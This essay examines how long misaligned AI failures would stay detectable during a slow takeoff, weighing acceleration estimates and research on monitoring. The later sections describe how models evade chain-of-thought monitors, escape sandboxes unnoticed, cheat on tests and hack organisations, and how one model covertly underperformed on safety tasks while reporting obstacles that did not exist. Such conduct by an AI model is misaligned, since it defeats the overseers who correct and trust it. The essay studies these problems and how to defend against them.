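Soares thinks governments' response to COVID-19 is a bad sign for AI, but Shah considers the pandemic a poor guide to a slow takeoff. Most institutions took about two months to act, from mid-January to mid-March 2020, which was too slow for the virus but would be fast enough if they had several years. Governments also faced a disease that was already spreading, whereas AI developers can learn from failures in weak systems and avoid deploying dangerous ones. Shah expected the causes of misalignment to stay much the same as AI improved, so those lessons would still apply to stronger systems.

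Raemon replied that institutions had failed at problems they already understood. American regulators obstructed efforts to expand testing, and governments delayed lockdowns for three weeks when simple arithmetic showed they were needed at once. Shah accepted that this undermined his suggestion that the pandemic was hard because so many of its problems were new, but he stood by his other points.

Raemon also expected AI companies to differ as countries had in responding to the virus, with some as careful as New Zealand and others lacking the political will to slow down. This is a serious difficulty for Shah, because a careful company can't protect itself from a superintelligence that someone else builds the way New Zealand could protect itself by closing its borders. Shah still put the chance of extinction in a slow takeoff below 80 percent, and probably below 50 percent, based only on his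 view that people could agree not to build powerful AI if alignment proved impossible.

Governments can also respond quickly and make things worse. *Warning shots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses Sputnik to show that a shock can change institutions. The Soviet Union launched the satellite in October 1957, and the United States founded NASA the following year to compete harder. A government alarmed by another country's AI might react the same way.

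Nuclear weapons are a more encouraging precedent. Sammy Martin describes an argument that people wouldn't keep deploying AI through a series of worsening accidents. On this view, expecting them to do so is like expecting that the United States and the Soviet Union would have used nuclear weapons whenever they offered a temporary advantage, and destroyed each other in the 1950s. Instead, both countries came to treat the weapons as too dangerous for ordinary wars. Martin also notes that if failures were very hard to patch, AI might cause enough accidents to put people off building the most dangerous systems. The nuclear analogy is imperfect, though, because AI is profitable in everyday use and a misaligned system can look harmless.

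The Cold War also included several near misses. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. Anders Sandberg finds the number of near misses slightly reassuring. If a nuclear war would have killed everyone, most histories that came close to one would have left no survivors. Survivors should therefore expect few near misses in their own history, especially from the years when there were the most warheads. Roughly the opposite is true, which suggests to Sandberg that near misses were less likely to end in extinction than one might fear. Martin concludes that something was pushing events firmly away from the worst outcomes.

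This is weak evidence about AI. Philosophers disagree about what people can infer from their own survival, and the effect Sandberg describes would be small if many people would have survived a nuclear war. The restraint also came partly from individuals like Petrov. If AI takes over judging alarms, the outcome may depend on whether it is aligned.

### AI as an ordinary technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, are hopeful for a different reason. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will transform the economy and society over decades. The journalist Derek Thompson notes in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that they still consider AI important, since they compare it to electricity, the car and the internet.

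Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between AI methods, applications and adoption, which advance at different speeds. A laboratory might develop a better model this year, but a hospital can't use it until somebody has built suitable software and the hospital has trained its staff and changed its procedures. The delay gives people time to discover faults while the old procedures still work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to stay in control, and controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs. They consider superintelligence, as usually conceived, incoherent.

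Kapoor and Narayanan have kept to this view. In June 2026, their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, described AI as "transformative but normal technology, not superintelligence." In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they wrote that it was strange for a single product, GPT-5, to change readers' minds about the future of AI. They planned to finish a book on the subject in late 2026 and publish it in 2027.

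*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it doesn't make the essay wrong. A better objection is that slow adoption protects people only from AI that other organizations must adopt before it can do harm. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's most important systems do AI research inside the company, where the procedures of outside institutions such as hospitals can't slow them down.

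### Small steps that nobody examines

Gradual progress can also make people careless. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum who thinks slow takeoff is safer overall contrasts it with two projects that had an obvious moment of danger. Before the first atomic bomb test, scientists calculated whether it might ignite the atmosphere, and before CERN started its particle collider, physicists examined whether it could cause a global catastrophe. A slow takeoff might have no such moment, and researchers could take each small step without much thought because the previous one had been safe.

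If a company upgrades its AI 50 times, and each upgrade has an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 64 percent. Yet every safe upgrade makes anyone who worries about the next one look more alarmist. Similarly, someone who never checks a calculator by hand, because it is so much more reliable than they are, can't notice if it is occasionally wrong. Small steps do help engineers, though, because a system that closely resembles the previous one is easier to understand.

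In another exchange with Shah, Kokotajlo imagined a company with a new AI far larger than any before it. The AI still makes silly mistakes, but it would clearly be very profitable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns that it may already be deceptive and able to take over the world. The company replies that any problems will be minor, because progress is gradual and nobody has seen a warning shot. It then releases the AI.

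Shah thought this was quite likely and said he would probably make similar arguments himself, though he would also consider the institute's reasons and how much caution such an enormous risk called for. The company is right to find the lack of warnings reassuring if clumsy deception comes first, but if Hubinger is right, people would see the same lack of warnings just before the systems turned against them together.

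## How long the period of detectable failures lasts

If Shah is right that AI will deceive people clumsily before it does so well, the length of the detection window depends on how much AI has to improve between those two stages (the capability gap) and how fast it improves. The gap runs from an AI that embezzles from its company and leaves obvious traces in the accounts to one whose false accounts no auditor would catch.

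Two people can expect the period of detectable failures to last equally long for different reasons. One may think that AI must improve a lot before its failures stop being detectable but is improving quickly, and the other that it needs to improve only a little but is improving slowly. Researchers have measured the pace of progress in several ways, but they know much less about how much improvement it would take.

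### The same gap at different speeds

If AI would take three years to cross the gap at the pace of some earlier period, the period of detectable failures lasts three years at that pace. It lasts 18 months if the pace doubles and stays there.

If the pace starts at the old level and doubles every six months, the window lasts about 14 months. Progress after *t* years equals (4^*t* − 1) / ln 4 years' worth at the old pace, which reaches three when *t* is about 1.18. The first six months bring about 0.7 years' worth and the next six about 1.4. The remaining 0.8 takes just over two months.

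Suppose a new safety rule comes into force 12 months after the incident that prompts it. The three windows then allow 3, 1.5 and about 1.2 rounds of response. A rule has no effect until it is in force, so governments get three full attempts in the first window and only one in each of the others. A company that can repair a fault in a month gets at least 14 attempts in any of the windows, although those repairs may not fix the underlying cause.

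The window also depends on the width of the gap, but less so if AI keeps accelerating:

| Time to cross the gap at the old pace | Window if the pace holds | If it doubles once | If it doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 12 months | 6 months | 7.5 months |
| 3 years | 36 months | 18 months | 14 months |
| 6 years | 72 months | 36 months | 19 months |

In the last column, going from a three-year gap to a six-year gap adds only five months. So if AI research really were speeding up like this, it would be little comfort to learn that skilled concealment is harder than people thought. The worst case here combines both kinds of acceleration: the pace has already doubled by the time someone notices the first failure, and it then keeps doubling every six months. In that case, AI crosses the three-year gap in under ten months, and the rule comes into force too late.

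All these figures are based on the assumption that AI gets better at concealment at the same rate as its other abilities improve. It might not, and almost all the available measurements of pace track those other abilities.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They examined internal test scores, computing power, headcount and use of AI, and held about 15 interviews.

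METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. For the three-year gap, the window would be about 28 months at 1.3 times the earlier pace and about 12 months at 3 times.

The main measurement behind this estimate is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. The guide *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the index uses item response theory, a way of comparing people who have sat different exams. This method estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability at the same time, so models don't all have to take the same tests. To look for acceleration, an analyst fits one straight line to the earlier scores and another to the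 later ones, then compares their slopes. Anthropic's version relies mostly on private tests, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones.

METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But Bot Mutiny reports that reasonable alternative analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. One explanation for the 1.4 figure is that the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Another is that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

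The result also depends on models that the public can't use. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump followed by normal progress. Including the internal models makes that reading harder to believe. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three internal models finished training between July and October 2026. People outside Anthropic therefore learn of an acceleration late, when less of the window is left.

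METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models wasn't the cause. AI was mostly assisting human researchers, though METR saw signs that it would soon do more on its own. METR found no significant bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the project and it wasn't confident in this conclusion.

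According to The Indian Express, staff using the most capable internal model said on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive, much more than a doubling. These were informal polls, and even an accurate answer wouldn't mean that models were improving 12 times as fast.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, has estimated how much more Anthropic's researchers were getting done in the second quarter of 2026, when the company's contributors added eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work, a standard economic formula gives an output increase of about 2.8 times, the square root of eight. This assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions. Even if researchers are 2.8 times as productive, they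 have to wait for computers to run their experiments, so progress will usually speed up by less.

Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusion, because METR had to let Anthropic redact anything that wasn't public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, which it said could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

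A doubling therefore seems the best single estimate for Anthropic, but the evidence for some acceleration is stronger than the evidence for that number. The estimate also applies to tasks with clear right answers, which METR listed as one reason it might have overestimated the acceleration. Another was that Anthropic's early progress might have been unusually slow. However, some growth rates had recently risen further, and more automation could raise them again.

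### A smaller change at Google DeepMind

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration of its AI research. An internal index built from 92 tests of its Gemini models rose by 0.091 points a month before April 1, 2026 and by 0.118 points a month afterwards, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ*, 2026). The later rate is about 1.3 times the earlier one, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

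The contradiction is smaller than it seems, because DeepMind's result is compatible with both no acceleration and a moderate one. A rate of 1.3 is at the low end of what METR considered plausible for Anthropic, and half a year of scores is very little data for detecting a change of that size. DeepMind's newest model at the time, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power.

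The company's other figures show that AI did a lot of work under close supervision. AI wrote more than 75 percent of DeepMind's production code. The share of code changes handed over entirely to an AI agent rose from 7.5 percent in April to 11.9 percent in September, so people still had to contribute to about 88 percent of them. People also chose the research directions and worked out why training runs had failed.

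DeepMind's assessment also drew on a survey of 12 senior staff, which deserves the same caution as a similar survey in Anthropic's February risk report. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's survey in May and wrote that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions weren't detailed enough. It also criticised Anthropic for concentrating on full automation and missing the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before then.

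Six weeks later, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more impressed. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent progress. His reported remarks included no measurement. AI's contribution may have grown after the October report, or he may have been describing the same help more generously. Mathur's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026) reports that he also said Google would keep people overseeing the process because of the risk of losing control.

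OpenAI's *Research acceleration* tracks what the company's agents can do without help. Their estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35 percent at launching them. These figures don't show how much faster OpenAI's models are improving, because the tasks that agents still fail may be slowing the rest of the work.

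### The public record

Anyone can follow the public version of the Epoch index. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI calculated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a five-point gain over the previous best takes only about four months.

One or two unusually high scores wouldn't be enough to show that the trend had changed. The starting point of the comparison also matters. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear earlier acceleration on several measures, apparently linked to the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. METR's comparison period began in March 2024, so it includes much of that faster progress. The recent pace may be well over double the 2023 pace.

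Epoch cautions that its measures lean toward programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and that progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much. Lying convincingly to an auditor can't be scored against an answer key, so an AI could gain many points on the index without getting much better at concealment. It could also learn to hide its mistakes without improving at mathematics.

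### How forecasters turn progress into a date

Measurements like these describe the recent past, so to estimate the length of a takeoff, forecasters need a model of what happens as AI takes over more of the research. METR's pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, notes that some economic models predict that many years of progress at the current rate will be compressed into months. The models differ mainly in their assumptions about what will hold progress back.

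Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model was an early attempt to calculate this in detail. It measures progress in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Takeoff starts when AI can do 20 percent of the cognitive tasks in the economy, weighted by their value, and ends when it can do all of them. Davidson's central assumption was that the second milestone would take about 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first. In the model, companies spend more on AI as it becomes more useful, and AI speeds up research on both chips and algorithms.

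Davidson's central estimate was that this would take about three years. Crossing a 10,000-fold gap in that time requires effective compute to grow more than 20-fold every year. At the same growth rate, crossing a 100-fold gap would take a year and a half. The width of the gap matters more than almost anything else in the model, and Davidson had to estimate it from indirect evidence, such as how ability varies with brain size in animals and how AI had improved with scale.

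In 2025, Forethought, a research group where Davidson now works, studied what would happen if AI completely automated AI research while the supply of chips stayed the same. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Davidson focused on *r*, the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency each time cumulative research effort doubles.

Better software gives the company more AI researchers, or faster ones, on the same chips. But new ideas also become harder to find. If *r* is above one, the extra researchers more than make up for the harder ideas, and each doubling comes sooner than the last. If it is below one, each takes longer. In the simplest version, every doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. Suppose that the first takes three months:

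| Value of *r* | Change in time from one doubling to the next | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 74 months |
| 1 | None | 30 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 19 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 10 months |

A modest change in *r* makes the difference between six years and less than one. In a follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central value of 1.2 but considered anything from 0.4 to 3.6 plausible. They estimated about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that more than ten years of progress would. In the first case, AI could cross the three-year gap before a 12-month rule came into force. But AI would need to have automated the research before it started crossing, and some clumsy failures would probably appear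 before then.

Critics of such models think that a shortage of computing power for experiments would slow progress, however many AI researchers a company had. The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*, tried to account for this in a model released at the end of 2025. In this model, AI first automates coding and then research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from the results. A researcher with better taste needs fewer experiments, and so less computing power, to make the same discovery. The speed of the final stage depends most on whether AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

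Researchers could test research taste separately from coding by having different AI models design experiments and draw conclusions while the same coding agent did all the programming. Better coding then couldn't explain a better result.

If newer models kept learning more from the same amount of computing power, a shortage of computing power would slow a takeoff much less. But a test of whether they do would have to use tasks small enough to repeat many times. Choosing experiments for the largest training runs may be a different skill, because a company can afford so few of those runs. DeepMind's staff were still choosing those experiments in October.

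The pace has surprised some close observers. Mowshowitz writes that the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz considers the doubling that METR found to be several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*, and thinks that extending the recent trend could put fully automated AI research less than a year away. According to iXBT, specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind who spoke to the consultancy Gladstone AI expected full automation in 3 to 12 months. These forecasts assume that no bottleneck appears, the part of its assessment that METR was least sure of.

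### Measuring the gap itself

These models estimate when AI will be able to do certain kinds of work, not when it will be able to hide its misbehaviour reliably. Anyone who wants to know how long the detection window will last has to guess how the two are related.

Concealment is harder to measure than programming because when a test finds no deception, the model may be honest or may have deceived the testers. Researchers can get around this by planting misbehaviour themselves and measuring how often an overseer finds it.

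METR ran an early experiment of this kind, described in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). AI agents worked on a set task while also pursuing a different one, and another model, the monitor, reviewed their actions and tried to flag the other task. The monitor's accuracy depended on the relative strength of the two models. METR also measured how much it helped the monitor to read the agents' written reasoning. METR had said in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that it wanted to find scaling laws for automated monitors, meaning regular patterns in how their effectiveness changes as models improve.

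To estimate the gap from such tests, researchers would have to repeat the same test on each new generation of models. Suppose a monitor catches 80 percent of the planted side tasks that one model carries out, and 60 percent for a model 14 points higher on the Epoch index. If detection kept declining in a straight line, the monitor would catch only 5 percent after about another 38 points, which would take 33 months at 14 points a year, or about 16 if the pace doubled. Two results are far too few to justify assuming a straight line, but a dozen might show whether detection declines steadily or collapses suddenly.

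The researchers would also need to repeat the test with the best monitor available at the time, because overseers improve too. With an old monitor, the gap could look nearly closed even though a newer one would still catch almost everything. An agent told to hide a side task may behave differently from one that has its own reasons to hide it, so the test can show what a model is able to conceal but not when it would choose to.

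Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, with the best models already scoring close to the maximum, so further improvement hardly shows.

Finally, the testers would need access to models before their release. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review in November, after Anthropic had finished training at least two more models.

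## Whether misbehaviour stays visible as AI grows more capable

The number of reported failures depends on how often AI systems misbehave and how often somebody notices. If reports fall from one generation of models to the next, developers may have fixed the problem, or the models may have become harder to catch.

OpenAI met this difficulty with GPT-6 Astra. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra set off about half as many serious misalignment warnings as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, Astra was also much better at controlling its written reasoning, which is one of the main things OpenAI's monitors read.

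### How reports can fall while failures rise

Suppose that failures double with each new generation of AI, while the share that anyone notices falls from 95 to 20 percent:

| Generation | Failures | Share noticed | Reports | Unseen failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 95% | 95 | 5 |
| 2 | 200 | 80% | 160 | 40 |
| 3 | 400 | 50% | 200 | 200 |
| 4 | 800 | 20% | 160 | 640 |

Between the third and fourth generations, failures double and unseen failures more than triple, but reports fall by a fifth. Someone who saw only the reports might think that failures had peaked. The fourth generation has the same number of reports as the second but 16 times as many unseen failures.

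These invented figures assume that failures keep increasing and that the share noticed eventually falls faster than failures rise. When failures double, reports fall only if the share noticed drops by more than half. If people had kept noticing 95 percent of failures, 160 reports in the fourth generation would mean about 168 failures, only eight of them unseen. Better monitoring can also make reports rise while failures fall. If a fifth generation had only 400 failures and people noticed 80 percent of them, reports would double to 320.

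Failures may also increase because people use AI more, so developers try to compare models on the same tasks. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes taking real conversations, removing identifying details and having different models continue from the same point. This controls for differences in workload, but monitors may still miss misbehaviour, and a model may detect that the situation is artificial. Surprisingly, OpenAI found that models that often reason about what a test is looking for respected warnings less often in tests than in real use. The tests were still of some value, because models that did better in them also tended to do better in real use.

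Astra's warnings came from a simulation like this, so a lighter workload probably doesn't explain why they halved. The warnings would also have halved if Astra had misbehaved as often as Sol and the monitors had noticed half as much of it.

Comparisons between companies have the same weakness. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, measured how often five models broke the rules of cybersecurity tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. AISI treated these as lower bounds, because its automated monitor might have missed some cases. Anyone who ranks the models by these rates is assuming that the monitor was equally likely to catch each model's violations. Nothing suggests a large difference,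 but if the monitor was more than about 1.8 times as likely to catch GPT-5.4's violations, Mythos Preview actually broke the rules more often.

The same tests are evidence against the first assumption behind the table. AISI found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it cheated, and thought training methods mattered a lot. The evidence for the second assumption, that visibility falls, is stronger.

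### What models leave out of their written reasoning

As in METR's experiment, developers have a second AI model, the monitor, check a model's actions and written reasoning, or "chain of thought". AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from the available evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2026 conference paper, found that monitors do better when they can read a model's reasoning than when they see only its actions, and that longer reasoning usually makes a model easier to monitor.

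In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), which drew on interviews with 25 experts, warned that people might become less able to oversee AI. AISI then tracked the properties that monitoring depends on while testing new models before release. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

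凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a test of how hard a maths problem a model could solve without writing down any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas no model AISI had tested before had got beyond about six minutes on the same scale. A monitor that reads reasoning can't catch a plan that the model never had to write down, so a model that can work out more without writing can form more elaborate plans that the monitor can't see.

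In another test, the researchers told models to leave certain things out of their reasoning. Recent models were better at this than earlier ones, though they still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models do this without being told to.

The researchers also asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a model can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards got out unnoticed in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. The newest model in the study, code-named DERWENT, got out unnoticed in 32 percent of its attempts, so misbehaviour doesn't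 necessarily become harder to detect with every new model. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

AISI concluded that monitoring still works, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to disguise or requires long reasoning, but saw no sign that the decline in monitorability would reverse by itself. Google DeepMind also acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon was less monitorable than earlier versions, and OpenAI reported a significant decline for Astra.

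Models have quickly become better at controlling their written reasoning. In March 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, GPT-5.4 followed instructions about how to write its reasoning only 0.3 percent of the time. When researchers told an earlier model, GPT-5.2, to avoid the word "XOR", it used the word, noticed its mistake and then used it four more times. OpenAI called this lack of control good news, since it suggested that models might also be unable to disguise their reasoning from monitors. Later that year, Astra followed such instructions 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5. These three figures are for fairly short reasoning, so they aren't directly comparable with the 0.3 percent.

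### Why written reasoning is becoming less informative

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, looks for the causes of poor monitorability. The researchers used two proxies for it: how well a model solves problems without writing its reasoning, and how well it can control what it writes. They examined how each changed with the main choices in building a model, which are its initial training on text, its architecture, its later training by reward, and its training on data generated by other models.

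Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training were also better at reasoning without writing their steps down. Some changes to model architecture also improved this ability. Reward-based training and model-generated data could each give a model more control over what it wrote. Wang and colleagues concluded that models would become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they became more intelligent.

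The first finding is the most troubling because these models owe much of their capability to predicting text well. Developers can choose a different architecture or different training data, but they are unlikely to give up better prediction. They still have some choice, though. The Russian business magazine Инк describes earlier OpenAI research in which a smaller model that reasoned at length sometimes matched a larger one that wrote little. The smaller model was easier to monitor but needed more computing power for each task. A company serving millions of requests would have to pay for that extra computing power, perhaps while its competitors didn't.

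Neither proxy directly measures detection. Инк also reports that, in separate tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors. The March study found that rewarding a model for solving problems with checkable answers cut its control over its reasoning more than tenfold, but Wang and colleagues found that such training can increase that control. The effect of this training probably depends on what developers reward, so it may be easier to change than the effect of better prediction.

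OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, fits the forecast. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the company's finding that the model evaded monitors of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra did in some tests. Monitors that saw both reasoning and actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

### A failure that people noticed before the monitors did

Researchers discovered one failure of GPT-6 Astra only because they noticed its work was poor. On safety and alignment tasks, it added unnecessary steps, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had created itself. In most cases its reasoning contained no obvious decision to do badly, and OpenAI's misalignment monitors didn't flag the behaviour.

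The researchers then gave Astra matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as work on making AI more capable. Astra met about 10 percent of the hidden marking criteria on the safety tasks and about 16 percent on the others, according to results quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. GPT-5.6 Sol had shown no such gap. Marcus Williams said there was no evidence that Astra was being strategic. It might have found the tasks suspicious but not wanted to refuse them openly.

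The comparison relied on results, so nobody had to know what Astra was thinking. But the researchers first had to suspect the right thing, and until they did, these failures belonged in the last column of the table. Williams also warned that misalignment might become harder to detect as developers reduce its visible forms, which resembles the influence-seeking that survives suppression in Christiano's stories.

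### Reading what models don't write

If models write down less of their reasoning, people may be able to read more of it from the models' internal activity. This activity consists of long lists of numbers, and interpretability researchers try to work out what they represent. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) explained that Anthropic's interpretability team had turned away from seeking a complete understanding of models. It now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

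*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic method for translating a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. The researchers trained one copy of a model to describe a pattern of activity in words and another to rebuild the pattern from the description alone. If the second copy succeeds, the description must contain much of the information in the pattern. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was in a test but its output didn't mention this. AI auditors using the method also did better than other auditors at investigating a deliberately misaligned model.

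The training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings by other methods. Lindsey writes that the concern about written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity.

Other researchers are making progress with individual neurons, the small units that make up a network. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons could help an auditor uncover hidden behaviours, although neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated from preliminary audits of one open model that roughly 90 percent of neurons have one main function, if each neuron's positive and negative activity are counted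 separately. In *I Can See Everything*, Mowshowitz considers this an important advance but not a sign that interpretability will soon be solved. An auditor who knows what each neuron does must still recognise a deceptive plan that involves many of them.

Developers might also train models to write more informative reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards reasoning according to how much it reveals about the model's eventual output. The training doesn't involve a monitor, so the model doesn't learn to fool one. The method improved monitorability in all three tested models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors, including one that had learned to hide things from a monitor. But reasoning that predicts what a model will do may still leave out why.

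A second kind of monitor can also help people estimate how many failures they are missing. Suppose one monitor reads a model's reasoning and catches 60 failures, another reads its internal activity and catches 50, and 30 of these failures are caught by both. The second monitor caught half of the failures that the first one found. If it catches half of all failures, there were 100, and the two monitors together missed 20. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. The estimate will be too low if failures that escape one monitor also tend to escape the other, which is likely if the model is hiding them.

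### More data and outside investigators

Wider use of AI gives people more chances to discover rare failures. A failure that happens once in a million tasks has about a 1 percent chance of appearing in 10,000 tests, but it will happen about 100 times in 100 million real tasks. Even if monitors notice only a fifth of those cases, developers will see about 20 and learn that the problem exists, though the other 80 will still have happened unnoticed. More data doesn't help with a kind of failure that monitors never recognise.

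Companies have started to collect much more of this data. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes monitoring of its most advanced models in most settings, including all internal use that involves tools. The system combines probes of internal activity with AI reviewers that read reasoning and actions. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in September 2026 the system took no more than 15 minutes to flag a model that had reached the live internet during training, and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later. When OpenAI replayed the July intrusion into Hugging Face, the new system raised an alarm more than 30 hours before the breach. The September case is better evidence, because OpenAI already knew about the July intrusion when it ran the replay.

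Old records can reveal failures that nobody noticed at the time. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,000 past test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations. Google disclosed in September that its model had hacked three companies in May, but only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it. A company can therefore know about a failure for some time before anyone outside can respond to it.

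Independent investigators could shorten that delay. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce to assess its models from inside the company. Apollo's team of six has four months to examine, among other things, whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert its safeguards. OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but it may not remove findings just because they are unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the choice of investigators but argues that they have less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised.

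Outsiders could also follow the trend if companies published comparable figures. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, another 2026 conference paper, proposes four indicators: how natural a model's reasoning is, how faithful it is, how much misbehaviour monitors detect, and how much the reasoning helps them detect it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published some of these, but not all four.

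### Coherent and haphazard failures

Visibility also depends on the way capable models fail. A system that consistently pursues the wrong goal may have a reason to hide it, but one that fails at random doesn't, and its mistakes are likely to look odd to anyone who checks. The argument that near-identical systems could wait and turn on people together relies on their failures being consistent rather than random.

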